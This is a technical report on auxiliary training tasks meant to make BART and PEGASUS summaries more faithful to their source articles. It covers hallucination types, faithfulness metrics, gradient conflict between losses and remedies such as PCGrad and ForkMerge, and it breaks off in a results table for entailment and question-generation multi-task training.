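# Auxiliary training tasks for faithful summarization with BART and PEGASUS, and how they can mislead the summary

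## Summarizers, unfaithful summaries and the idea of an auxiliary task

An automatic summarizer is a computer program that produces a short version of a document. Extractive summarizers copy sentences from the document. Abstractive summarizers write new sentences, so they can make claims that the document does not support. Two abstractive summarizers from 2019, BART (from Facebook) and PEGASUS (from Google), were for years the standard models for studying this problem and testing fixes. One type of fix gives the model a second task while it learns to summarize, such as picking out the names that belong in the summary or answering questions about the document. Researchers hope that this practice with facts will help the model get them right in its summaries. General-purpose language models now write summaries too, and the section on pre-training covers their error rates.

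### How an encoder-decoder model writes

BART and PEGASUS both use the Transformer, a neural network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. One half, the encoder, reads the document as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and the text around it. The other half, the decoder, writes the summary one token at a time. At each step, it takes in the tokens written so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

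The decoder gets at the document through cross-attention. Each decoder layer computes a query vector from its current state, and a key vector and a value vector from every encoded token. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and with d_k the length of a key, the layer computes

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The softmax turns the match between a query and each key into weights that sum to one, so the result is a weighted average of the values. That average comes mostly from the document tokens whose keys match the query well.

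Cross-attention lets the decoder look up information in the source document, but nothing in the formula forces the decoder's output to depend on that information. The decoder also attends to its own earlier tokens, and its weights hold general knowledge about which words tend to follow which. It can produce a fluent next word from those two things alone.

Training on the main task, writing the summary, uses pairs of a document D and a reference summary that a person wrote. The loss is the quantity that training pushes down. In the form that Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BRIO*, give for BART and PEGASUS, it adds up over the reference tokens s*₁ to s*ₗ:

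$$L_{\text{sum}}=-\sum_{j=1}^{l}\log p(s^*_j \mid D, s^*_{<j})$$

The correct next token adds about 0.7 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. Training then adjusts the weights of the encoder and decoder together to make the reference summary more probable.

The term s*₍<j₎ means that during training the decoder always continues from the correct preceding words of the reference, even where it would have predicted something different. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) calls this by its usual name, teacher forcing, and describes its drawback. When the finished model summarizes a new document, there is no reference, so the decoder has to continue from its own output. If it writes a wrong name, it has to continue from an error, which it never did in training, and errors can accumulate. Researchers call this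 mismatch between training and use exposure bias. *BRIDO* (2025) treats it as one cause of hallucination, the common term for unsupported content, and cites work on machine translation in which reducing exposure bias also reduced hallucination.

### BART, PEGASUS and their training data

Reference summaries are scarce, so both models first learn from ordinary text, a stage called pre-training. In *BART*, Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) train the model to restore damaged text. They replace stretches of words, three words long on average, with a single mask symbol each until 30% of the tokens are masked, and they shuffle the sentences. The encoder reads the damaged version, and the decoder must reproduce the full original. A mask can stand for any number of words, including none, so the model must also predict how many are missing. They trained the large version this way on 160 gigabytes of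 news, books, stories and web text.

*PEGASUS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) sought a pre-training task closer to summarizing. The researchers remove whole sentences from a document and train the decoder to write only those sentences, one after another, from what remains. They score each sentence by how many words it shares with the rest of the document and select the highest-scoring ones, on the theory that a sentence that overlaps with everything else probably carries the main point. For the final model, they selected 45% of the sentences but left a fifth of those in place to encourage copying. In both tasks, a missing sentence or phrase may contain a name that occurs nowhere else in the text, and then the model can lower its loss only by guessing.

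In the next stage, fine-tuning, the encoder receives an intact article and the decoder learns to write its reference summary, with L_sum as the loss. Nearly all experiments in this field use one or both of two news collections for fine-tuning.

CNN/DailyMail holds about 312,000 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. It began as material for question answering, and other researchers later turned it into a summarization dataset by joining the bullet-point highlights that accompany each article (Guo, Clavel and colleagues, 2022, *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency*). The highlights stay close to the text, and copying an article's first three sentences does well on this dataset.

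Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) built XSum, described in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, from 226,711 BBC articles. They removed the introductory sentence from each article and used it as the reference summary for the rest. They wanted a dataset on which copying would fail, and 83% of the two-word sequences in XSum references do not occur in the article, against about 54% for CNN and DailyMail. BART and PEGASUS made their largest gains on XSum. The best earlier system that Lewis and colleagues list scored 16.5 on ROUGE-2, a word-overlap score explained below, while BART scored 22.3 and PEGASUS 24.6.

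### Faithful, true, and two kinds of error

A summary is faithful if the source document supports everything in it. Whether it is true in the world is a separate matter. Take this invented news item:

> Westmere Bridge closed on Monday after engineers found cracks in two of its supports. Councillor Dina Marsh said that repairs would take six weeks. The ferry company Tidewell will run extra boats until the bridge reopens.

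And three summaries of it:

1. Cracks in two supports have closed Westmere Bridge, and a councillor expects repairs to take six weeks.
2. Westmere Bridge has closed after the ferry company Tidewell found cracks in its supports.
3. Westmere Bridge in Norfolk has closed after engineers found cracks in its supports.

The first summary is faithful, and would still be faithful if the reporter had got the story wrong and the engineers had found rust. The summary that makes Tidewell the inspector contains an intrinsic error, because it builds a false statement out of material in the source. The summary that mentions Norfolk contains an extrinsic error, because it adds something the source does not contain. The bridge may well be in Norfolk, in which case the summary is true but still unfaithful.

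The terms come from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), and the border between them is less clear than the example suggests. Maynez and colleagues count any misrepresentation of source material as intrinsic. A later survey, *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022), uses a narrower definition, in which the source must contradict the statement. One of Maynez and colleagues' own examples meets only the wider definition: a summary calls Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", but the article mentions him only as a candidate for the office and doesn't indicate whether he held it before. This report uses the wider definition.

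Li and colleagues also relay a finer division of intrinsic errors. A summary can get the verb wrong, such as by saying that a regulator rejected a vaccine it had approved. It can also get the person, thing, time or place wrong, use a pronoun that refers to the wrong party, or put two events in the wrong order. Only some of these errors involve names, which matters when an auxiliary task deals with nothing else.

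Studies disagree about how often extrinsic hallucinations are true. Maynez and colleagues had annotators check the summaries of four systems older than BART against Wikipedia and web search, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) describes a name-by-name check of 800 BART summaries of XSum articles, and Li and colleagues report that more than half of such unsupported names are correct. The two figures count different things. Maynez and colleagues counted an unfaithful summary as factual only if all three annotators judged it so, whereas the other figure counts each correct name separately. BART had also been trained on far more background text. Neither figure gives a reader much reason to rely on a summary without opening the article.

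### Why the ordinary loss does not secure faithfulness

L_sum depends only on the probability of the reference token and has no term for whether the source supports a word. If the reference has "engineers", the loss is the same whether the model leans towards "inspectors" or, equally strongly, towards "Tidewell". In practice, trainers often use label smoothing, which reserves a little of the target probability for the other tokens in the vocabulary. This probability is spread evenly, so the loss is still the same for a near-synonym and a falsehood.

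This would matter less if the references a model learns to imitate were faithful, but most in XSum are not. Maynez and colleagues gave 500 XSum references to three annotators each and found unsupported content in 76.9% of them, extrinsic in 73.1% and intrinsic in 7.4%. This happens because each reference is the article's opening sentence, which can include a full name, a place or a title that the journalist doesn't need to repeat in the rest of the text. Guo and colleagues show an article about a cyclist whose reference has "Katie Archibald" winning "in Paris", though the remaining text calls her only "Archibald" and never mentions the city.

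Xiao and Carenini (2022), in *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency*, counted named entities, which include people, places, organizations and items such as dates. They found that 80.4% of the entities in CNN/DailyMail references also occur in the source, compared with 39.9% in XSum. An earlier count by Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, gives higher figures of 96.6% and 79.3%. XSum is clearly worse on both counts. Much of the difference between the two papers comes from their counting rules. Nan and colleagues accept partial matches, so "Obama" in the article covers "Barack Obama" in the summary, and they leave out dates, times and numerals because these are hard to match. They find 2.1 entities in the average XSum reference, while Xiao and Carenini find 2.7. Anyone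 comparing results across papers should first check which count each paper uses.

Suppose the reference for the bridge article is the sentence that mentions Norfolk. Training can lower the loss on that word only by making "Norfolk" more probable after "Westmere Bridge in", even though nothing in the article supports it. Over tens of thousands of such pairs, the model learns to include a place name in a BBC-style opening, even when the article doesn't give one. The outputs of trained models support this. Xiao and Carenini fine-tuned PEGASUS on XSum and found that 41.2% of the entities in its summaries occurred in the source, almost the same share as in the training references.

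Cleaning the references helps. Nan and colleagues removed every reference sentence that contained an unmatched name, which eliminated about a third of the XSum training pairs, and the share of names in BART's summaries with a match in the source rose from 93.6% to 98.2% on their lenient count. Xiao and Carenini's stricter rule leaves only about 42,000 of 204,000 training pairs. But bad references cannot be the whole explanation. The systems that Maynez and colleagues tested made intrinsic errors in 17% to 20% of their summaries, more than twice the rate in the references, so the models were adding distortions of their own. Lewis and colleagues print a BART summary of an article on coral reefs that attributes the research to a study "in the journal Science", which is plausible in a news summary but has no support in the source text.

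### What the measures catch and miss

Claims that an auxiliary task made summaries more faithful rest on a handful of measures, none of which measures faithfulness in full.

ROUGE measures how much a summary overlaps with a reference summary, without using the source article. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared two-word sequences, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words in common. One of the older systems in Maynez and colleagues' study summarized an article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for London mayor by saying that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor. That summary scored 45.7 on ROUGE-1, well above the system's average of 30. BERTScore gives credit for paraphrase by comparing word vectors from BERT, a pre-trained language model, instead of requiring exact word matches, but it also normally compares the summary with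 the reference. Across 2,500 summaries, ROUGE-1 and BERTScore had rank correlations of only 0.20 and 0.19 with human judgements of faithfulness, where 1 is perfect agreement. A textual entailment classifier, which estimates whether one text follows from another, had a correlation of 0.43.

FactCC does use the source. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, trained it to judge each summary sentence as consistent or inconsistent with the whole document. They had no large collection of real errors, so they made artificial ones by rule, taking sentences from news articles and swapping a name, a number or a pronoun, or inserting or deleting a "not". On 503 real summary sentences, FactCC's accuracy was 74% with both classes weighted equally, where guessing gives 50%. A gap that matters for XSum is that the artificial errors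 include no name from outside the document, like Norfolk in the bridge example. The swapped-in name always comes from the same document, as Tidewell does.

Question-answering measures are based on the idea that a question should get the same answer from the summary as from the source. *QuestEval* (2021), which recurs in later sections, needs no reference summary, and its developers report a much better correlation with human judgement than earlier measures had. It also combines factual consistency with relevance and information selection, so a summary may score higher because it covers more of what matters, even if it contains just as many false statements. Maynez and colleagues built a simpler question-answering measure, which had a correlation with faithfulness of just 0.04. This was partly because a question generated from a false summary can contain the falsehood, and the answering model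 will still find a matching answer in the source.

Source precision is the count already met above, turned into a score. With NE(·) for the set of named entities in a text, D for the source and S for the summary,

$$\text{source precision}=\frac{|NE(D)\cap NE(S)|}{|NE(S)|}$$

The summary with Norfolk scores 50%, since one of its two names is in the source. The summary in which Tidewell inspects the bridge scores 100%. Nan and colleagues, who introduced the measure, acknowledge that it detects names missing from the source but not wrong relations between names that are there. A strict count that includes numbers can also penalize a correct inference. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a summary that correctly reports three fugitives although the word "three" never occurs in the article.

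Researchers check all of these against human judgement, which is less reliable than one would like. Kryściński and colleagues gave up collecting labels from crowd workers because the workers agreed too little. They cite a study that needed twelve annotators per example to reach respectable agreement. *FEQA* (2020) reports lower agreement on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail, which suggests that people, too, find errors harder to spot when a summary rephrases heavily. The results also depend on what judges are asked. When Zhang and colleagues asked raters to grade summaries from 1 to 5 with the article in front of them, PEGASUS did as well as the human-written references on XSum. Given what those references contain, a grade for general quality cannot replace a check of the facts.

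### The auxiliary task

An auxiliary task is a second objective that a model trains on alongside the main one, in order to do the main one better. The usual way to combine them is to add the losses:

$$L=L_{\text{sum}}+\lambda L_{\text{aux}}$$

The loss weight λ sets how much the auxiliary loss counts. At zero the model is an ordinary summarizer. Li and colleagues list auxiliary tasks as one family of methods against unfaithfulness, alongside others such as correcting the summary after the model has written it. L_sum doesn't measure whether the source supports a word, so auxiliary-task methods add a loss term that does. Designs differ in what they do with the auxiliary prediction, and this largely determines how a mistake in it can harm the summary.

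In a supervision-only task, the decoder never receives the auxiliary prediction. Nan and colleagues put a small classifier on top of BART's encoder and trained it, with λ between 0.1 and 0.5, to mark the source tokens that belong to names in the reference summary. This task can affect the summary only by changing the encoder's weights, which both losses train. The gold labels, the correct answers for the classifier, come from the reference but can mark only tokens in the source. For the bridge article, the classifier would learn to mark "Westmere Bridge". It would learn nothing about "Norfolk", which is not in the source, while L_sum would still reward the word.

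Feeding an auxiliary prediction back into the model lets it reach the decoder. Xiao and Carenini added to PEGASUS a mechanism for copying names from the source. One version also has a component that estimates the probability that each name belongs in the summary, and the model multiplies its score for copying a name by this estimate as it writes. The auxiliary task, including any errors it makes, therefore affects the output directly. When the model summarizes a new article, it has only its own predicted labels instead of gold ones, so a low estimate for the one name that matters will push that name out of the summary.

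The third form needs no separate label for names or facts, because it computes the second loss on whole summaries. Liu and colleagues let the model generate several candidate summaries of each training article, rank them by quality, and add a penalty whenever the model gives a worse candidate a higher probability than a better one. The penalty seemed necessary because, when BART compared two candidates it had generated, it gave the better one the higher probability only 54.8% of the time, barely above chance. Unlike ordinary training, this method trains the model on its own text. But its effect depends on how quality is measured. Liu and colleagues used ROUGE, so their second loss trains the model to resemble the reference summary, including its mention of Norfolk.

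## How a second loss changes a shared model

Training changes a model's weights in small steps. At each step, the computer works out the gradient of the loss, a list with one number per weight that gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. It then moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction. With an auxiliary task, the loss is the sum from the previous section:

$$L=L_{\text{sum}}+\lambda L_{\text{aux}}$$

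When a model trains on the sum of two losses, the total gradient is the sum of their gradients, so each step is a compromise between the directions that would reduce each loss alone. The effect depends on where the auxiliary task attaches to the model.

### Which weights each loss reaches

Take an auxiliary task in which a small classifier labels names. The classifier has weights of its own, and it reads vectors from either the encoder or the decoder. A loss can only change weights that its value depends on, which gives the following pattern, with ∇ standing for "gradient of":

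| Weights | Classifier on the encoder | Classifier on the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | ∇L_sum + λ∇L_aux | ∇L_sum + λ∇L_aux |
| Decoder, below the classifier | ∇L_sum | ∇L_sum + λ∇L_aux |
| Classifier | λ∇L_aux | λ∇L_aux |

A classifier on the decoder also affects the encoder, because the decoder's vectors depend on the encoded document through cross-attention. With a classifier on the encoder, such as the one Nan and colleagues added to BART, only the summary loss trains the weights that the decoder doesn't share with the encoder. This classifier can change the document representation that the decoder receives, but it cannot directly change how much the decoder relies on the document rather than on its own preceding words. That balance may be the source of a tendency like adding "Norfolk". A classifier on the decoder can change the balance, though its training is subject to the same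 exposure bias as the decoder's.

The loss weight λ scales the auxiliary gradient in both the shared weights and the classifier's own weights. Li, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Unprejudiced Training Auxiliary Tasks Makes Primary Better*, argue that the small loss weights people usually choose leave the auxiliary task badly trained, so it does little to help the main task. In a comparison on street scenes, the main task was labelling the parts of the image and the auxiliary task was estimating depth. An earlier method that gave depth estimation a tenth of the main task's weight did worse on both tasks than their more balanced scheme, which trains each classifier at full strength and shrinks the auxiliary gradient only where it enters the shared encoder. It is unclear how much this matters for a summarizer, because Adam, a common optimizer, divides each weight's gradient by its recent size,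 which largely cancels the effect of a small λ on weights that only the auxiliary loss reaches.

### The auxiliary loss as a relaxed constraint

Researchers often call an auxiliary loss a regularizer, meaning something added to training that narrows the range of solutions in the hope that the model will do better on new data. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Structured Query Understanding Framework for Industrial Semantic Search*, spell out one way to read this. Suppose the aim were to minimize the summary loss on the condition that the auxiliary loss stays below some limit ε:

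$$\min_\theta L_{\text{sum}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{aux}}(\theta)\le\varepsilon$$

The standard method for such problems replaces the condition with a price λ for breaking it:

$$L_{\text{sum}}(\theta)+\lambda\,(L_{\text{aux}}(\theta)-\varepsilon)$$

For a fixed λ, the term −λε is constant and doesn't affect which weights are best, so dropping it leaves the joint loss. The constraint is relaxed because nothing enforces the limit anymore. A model can perform badly on the auxiliary task if doing so lowers the summary loss enough to offset the weighted auxiliary loss. In convex problems (roughly, those with a single valley), some λ reproduces the constrained solution under mild conditions. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, so for BART the joint loss can be interpreted this way, but the equivalence isn't guaranteed.

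Their second reading treats the auxiliary loss as a quadratic penalty for moving away from the pre-trained weights in directions that damage the auxiliary task. That derivation leaves out the gradient of the auxiliary loss at the pre-trained weights. This is reasonable if the pre-trained model already does the auxiliary task about as well as it can, but a new name classifier starts untrained, and its loss pulls the encoder away from the pre-trained weights from the first step.

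In the same paper, researchers at LinkedIn trained a small language model to turn job searches into structured fields. Training it on all the fields together, rather than on locations alone, raised its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) for locations from 0.885 to 0.924. But the jointly trained model did worse on general tests of whether one sentence follows from another. This may, they suggest, be due to interference between objectives. A similar loss would be a problem for a summarizer, because a faithful summary has to follow from its source.

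### What one step does to the summary loss

Let g₀ be the gradient of the summary loss and g₁ the gradient of the auxiliary loss, both over all the model's weights, with zeros where a loss doesn't reach. With learning rate η, which sets the size of the step, the update is

$$\theta' = \theta-\eta\,(g_0+\lambda g_1)$$

For a small step, the change in the summary loss is approximately its gradient multiplied by the change in the weights:

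$$L_{\text{sum}}(\theta')-L_{\text{sum}}(\theta)\approx g_0\cdot(\theta'-\theta)=-\eta\left(\|g_0\|^2+\lambda\,g_0\cdot g_1\right)$$

The term ‖g₀‖² is the progress from training on the summary loss alone. The dot product g₀·g₁ is positive if the two gradients broadly agree and negative if they conflict. Only weights that affect both losses contribute to the dot product.

A conflict on its own only slows the summary loss down. The step raises that loss when

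$$\lambda\,g_0\cdot g_1<-\|g_0\|^2$$

so harm takes a conflict together with an auxiliary gradient that is large enough after weighting. Take a model with just two weights, where g₀ = (1, 0) and g₁ = (−3, 4). The dot product is −3 and ‖g₀‖² is 1. With λ = 0.5, the change is −η(1 − 1.5), and the summary loss rises by 0.5η. With λ = 0.1, it is −η(1 − 0.3), and the loss falls by 0.7η. Without the auxiliary task it would have fallen by η. The break-even point is λ = 1/3.

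Setting λ too small is also a problem, because the auxiliary loss can rise. By the same reasoning, that loss changes by −η(g₀·g₁ + λ‖g₁‖²), which here is −η(−3 + 25λ). At λ = 0.1 it rises by 0.5η, so this step makes the model worse at the auxiliary task it is meant to learn from. Both losses fall only if λ lies between 0.12 and 0.33.

These figures describe a single moment in training and assume plain gradient steps small enough for the approximation to hold. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with one weight, a main loss of (θ − 10)² and an auxiliary loss of θ². At θ = −20, increasing θ lowers both losses, so the auxiliary task speeds up learning. At θ = 5, the gradients point in opposite directions. With λ = 1 they cancel, so joint training stops there, although the main loss is lowest at θ = 10. An auxiliary task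 can therefore help early in training and hold the model back later, but λ normally stays fixed throughout.

### Removing the conflict

Du and colleagues' remedy is to leave out the auxiliary gradient at any step where its dot product with the main gradient is negative. They prove that this rule still reaches a local minimum of the main loss if the steps are small enough, though perhaps more slowly than training without the auxiliary task. They tested it on pairs of image classes, with recognizing one class as the main task and recognizing the other as the auxiliary task. For unrelated pairs, such as traffic lights and rock pythons, ordinary joint training did worse than single-task training throughout. The rule eventually recovered single-task accuracy, but it didn't start blocking the auxiliary task until around step 15,000. The sign of the dot product is also noisy, because the gradients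 are computed from small batches of examples.

Gradient projection keeps part of the auxiliary gradient. The best-known version is PCGrad, from Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*. When two gradients conflict, it removes from each the component that points against the other. For the auxiliary gradient:

$$g_1'=g_1-\frac{g_1\cdot g_0}{\|g_0\|^2}\,g_0$$

In the example, this turns (−3, 4) into (0, 4), which has no first-order effect on the summary loss. PCGrad does the same to the summary gradient, turning (1, 0) into (0.64, 0.48). The table compares the updates, with changes in units of η. Any λ multiplies the auxiliary gradient before the two gradients are added.

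| Update | Summary loss, λ = 0.5 | Auxiliary loss, λ = 0.5 | Summary loss, λ = 0.1 | Auxiliary loss, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | +0.5 | −9.5 | −0.7 | +0.5 |
| Auxiliary gradient dropped | −1 | +3 | −1 | +3 |
| Only the auxiliary gradient projected | −1 | −5 | −1 | +1.4 |
| PCGrad, both projected | −0.64 | −8 | −0.64 | −1.6 |

PCGrad lowers both losses at either value of λ, but with λ = 0.1 it lowers the summary loss slightly less than the plain sum does. PCGrad was designed for tasks that matter equally. For a summarizer, where only the summary matters, projecting just the auxiliary gradient protects the summary loss better.

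Yu and colleagues argue that conflict between gradients does harm when it coincides with a large difference in gradient size and with high curvature, meaning that the slopes change quickly as the weights change. A step then improves the dominant task less, and harms the other task more, than the slopes would suggest. Conflict alone isn't harmful in their view, because the plain sum of the gradients is still the correct direction for lowering the joint loss. Their theorem on when a PCGrad step beats an ordinary one requires all three conditions and a sufficiently large learning rate. It concerns the joint loss, so it doesn't guarantee a better summary loss.

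Projection also resembles ordinary loss weighting. *MAdam* (2026) shows that PCGrad's output is always a weighted sum of the original gradients, with weights that change from step to step. In the example with λ = 0.5, the PCGrad update equals a plain update with λ of about 0.25 and a step 2.5 times as long. That λ is within the range where both losses fall, so choosing 0.25 from the start would have made projection unnecessary at this step.

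### Negative transfer

Negative transfer occurs when training on another task lowers performance on the main task, measured on new data. Training loss only partly predicts this performance. In *ForkMerge*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) measure transfer as the main-task score after joint training minus the score after training on the main task alone. They call negative transfer weak if a better choice of λ would avoid it, and strong if every λ above zero lowers the main-task score.

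Their main tests used DomainNet, which has pictures of the same 345 kinds of object in six styles, including photographs, paintings and quick sketches. The main task was to recognize objects in one style, and the auxiliary task was to recognize them in another. When the two tasks had equal weight, 23 of the 30 pairs showed negative transfer. When all the other styles served as auxiliary tasks, accuracy on quick sketches fell from 73.0% to 50.8%, while accuracy on clip art rose slightly, from 77.6% to 78.0%.

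They also tested whether gradient conflict predicted the damage. Starting from the same half-trained model, they took one joint step and measured performance on held-out images. The correlation was weak, and some of the worst transfer occurred when the gradients were closely aligned. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, often conflicts with the main gradient and still improves results, because it limits how closely a model fits quirks in its training data. An auxiliary task can do the same. A better predictor was whether the auxiliary data made the training mix less like the test data. For paintings, a little auxiliary data brought the mix closer to the test images, but more pushed it away. For quick sketches, any amount made the match worse.

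So ForkMerge, their method, ignores the angle between gradients and tests the result directly:

1. Make two copies of the current model.
2. Train one copy on the main task alone and the other on both tasks, for a set number of steps.
3. Average the weights of the copies, trying different proportions, and keep the average that scores best on validation data (examples held back from training).
4. Start both copies again from that model and repeat.

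For a single gradient step, giving the jointly trained copy a share of 0.3 in the average is equivalent to multiplying its auxiliary weight by 0.3. Over many steps, the equivalence is only approximate. The method can reduce the auxiliary task's influence late in training, or set it to zero for a round when the joint copy doesn't help, but it requires training two models at once.

On DomainNet, single-task training reached an average accuracy of 69.8%. Equal weights (63.0%), PCGrad (63.3%) and Du and colleagues' rule (62.3%) did worse, while ForkMerge (71.1%) did better. Training on everything first and then on the main task alone, a simpler procedure than ForkMerge, reached 70.4%.

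### Do the remedies beat a well-chosen λ?

Much of the apparent advantage of methods like ForkMerge comes from comparing them with equal weights, but anyone with one auxiliary task can choose a different weight. When Jiang and colleagues also searched over fixed weights, in image classification with few labels, ForkMerge's lead was modest. Its error rate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, was 13.1%, compared with 13.8% for the best fixed weights and 15.7% for equal weights.

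Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, looked at the question more directly. They compared equal weights, well-chosen fixed weights and the best specialized optimizer on three problems. The scores give the average percentage change from training a separate model for each task, so higher is better:

| Problem | Equal weights | Fixed weights | Best specialized optimizer |
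|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping handwritten digits | −9.0 | −3.3 | −2.1 |
| Street scenes, three tasks | −5.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Eleven properties of molecules | −135.7 | −53.7 | −53.6 |

In Gama and Grassi's three tests, fixed weights nearly matched the best optimizer, and PCGrad was never the best. On the digits, PCGrad scored −8.2, barely above equal weights. But Gama and Grassi got the fixed weights by first running a specialized optimizer and taking the values it converged to. On the molecules, one set of weights found this way gave results from about −50 to −95. The tests also treat all tasks as equally important and include no language tasks.

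With fixed loss weights, a summarizer with one auxiliary task has only one weight to choose, and four or five fine-tuning runs cover the plausible range. The usual objection to fixed weights is the computation needed to find them, which is a serious problem when there are many tasks. *AutoScale* (2025) notes that even efficient searches need several training runs, and it proposes a way to find the weights in one.

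The recent evidence on projection for language models is mixed. In *PiKE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) tracked gradients while pre-training models of up to a billion weights on several languages and kinds of text. The cosine between two gradients, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, seldom fell below −0.1. PCGrad performed about the same as plain mixing, as the formula predicts, because projection changes almost nothing when gradients are nearly at right angles. *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (2026) also found little benefit outside language. PCGrad lowered the loss from 4.20 to 4.19 on one dataset and from 18.95 to 18.84 on another, and did worse than plain joint training on a third.

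The best evidence for projection comes from Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train Llama and Qwen models on mathematics and chat together. The gradients often conflicted. PCGrad raised the average score from 25.9 to 30.1 for Llama and from 40.4 to 44.2 for Qwen. Applying it separately to each part of the network gave 30.2 and 44.9. Changing the mix of data didn't remove the interference, since a Qwen model trained on 90% mathematics still did worse at mathematics than one trained on mathematics alone. They didn't compare projection with a tuned weight λ on each task's loss, so the result shows only that projection beats naive mixing.

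None of these experiments trained BART or PEGASUS to summarize. A name classifier and a summary decoder are less alike than two languages in pre-training, so conflict between the tasks may be more common than Li, Deng and colleagues found. Even so, it makes sense to try several values of λ first, including zero, and to use projection or ForkMerge if none works well.

### A likelier reference is not a more faithful summary

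All of these methods protect the main task only as measured by its loss or validation score. A summarizer's loss, L_sum, falls whenever the reference summary becomes more likely, even if the added probability goes to a word the source doesn't support, like "Norfolk".

Suppose the auxiliary task is to predict every name in the reference, including names that the article never mentions. In the bridge example, the auxiliary and summary gradients can then align, because both make the model more likely to supply a county. Du and colleagues' rule would keep the auxiliary gradient, and PCGrad would not change it. ForkMerge might well give the task more influence if it selected models by their ROUGE score. Testing on held-out data would not reveal the problem, because XSum's validation references have the same kinds of unsupported details as its training references. The transfer would be positive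 by every measure in this section, even though the model had learned to add more unsupported content.

Suppose instead that the auxiliary task teaches the model to avoid names missing from the source. Its gradient conflicts with the summary gradient on this article, but the conflict is useful, as the two-weight example illustrates. Suppose a perfect measure of unsupported content has gradient (−1, 1). A step on the summary loss alone raises unsupported content by η. The joint step with λ = 0.5, which looked harmful because it raised the summary loss by 0.5η, lowers unsupported content by 2.5η. PCGrad shrinks that reduction to 1.84η, and dropping the auxiliary gradient leaves only the summary step, which raises unsupported content by η.

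No such perfect measure exists, but the example matters for choosing λ because the value that gives the lowest summary loss or the highest ROUGE score may not give the most faithful summaries. Choosing λ for faithfulness requires checking the summaries that each value produces against the source article, for example with source precision or human judgement.

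## Training on entailment, question generation and other complete tasks

The oldest way to give a summarizer an auxiliary task is to also train it on another complete language-processing task that has its own dataset. The auxiliary examples don't come from reference summaries, so they contain no unsupported details like "Norfolk" for the model to imitate. This design is supervision-only, so the second task isn't used when the finished model summarizes an article.

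Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal (2018) used two such tasks in *Soft Layer-Specific Multi-Task Summarization with Entailment and Question Generation*. In entailment generation, the model reads a sentence and writes another that follows from it, as a faithful summary follows from its source. Given a sentence about people on a paved street hung with red lanterns, their model wrote "People walk down the street," which drops details and adds nothing. For this task, the model trained on about 190,000 entailed pairs from SNLI, a dataset built on image captions.

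The other task, question generation, is meant to teach salience. The model reads a sentence and writes a question that the sentence answers, so it has to pick out a detail worth asking about. Given a sentence about a college founded in 1865, it asked for the year. Guo and colleagues took about 100,000 sentence-question pairs from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia.

### Which layers the tasks share

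Their summarizer predates BART and was not pre-trained on ordinary text. It was an LSTM, a network that processes tokens in order and updates a running state, with two encoder layers, two decoder layers and 23 million weights. It could copy words from the source, and an extra loss discouraged it from attending to the same passage repeatedly.

Each task has its own model of this shape, and the three models share only the upper encoder layer, the attention weights and the first decoder layer. The layers nearest the input and output words stay separate because they are thought to deal with the form of words, which differs between captions and news, while the shared layers deal more with meaning.

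The sharing is also soft. In ordinary "hard" sharing, the tasks use the same weights, and the auxiliary gradient acts on them directly. Here each task keeps its own copy, and the summarizer pays a penalty for the distance between its copy θₛ and the auxiliary model's copy ψₛ:

$$L=L_{\text{sum}}+L_{\text{cov}}+\gamma\,\|\theta_s-\psi_s\|$$

L_cov is the loss against repetition. The auxiliary gradient updates only ψₛ, and the penalty then pulls θₛ towards ψₛ. With one auxiliary task, γ was 0.00005 on the CNN/DailyMail news articles.

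Training alternated between the datasets. On CNN/DailyMail, every three batches of summarization were followed by two of the auxiliary task. When both auxiliary tasks were used, four batches of summarization were followed by three of each. This mixing ratio works much like the loss weight λ in a joint loss. All the models started about 90% trained on their own tasks, because untrained auxiliary models could pull the summarizer towards random weights and a fully trained summarizer got stuck.

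### Small ROUGE gains and fewer unsupported names

Guo and colleagues also tested on Gigaword, which pairs the first sentence of a news article with its headline and has 3.8 million training examples.

| Training | CNN/DailyMail ROUGE-1 | CNN/DailyMail ROUGE-2 | Gigaword ROUGE-1 | Gigaword ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization only | 39.56 | 17.52 | 34.26 | 16.40 |
| With entailment generation | 39.84 | 17.63 | 35.45 | 17.16 |
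| With question generation | 39.73 | 17.59 | 35.48 | 17.31 |
| With both | 39.81 | 17.64 | 35.98 | 17.76 |

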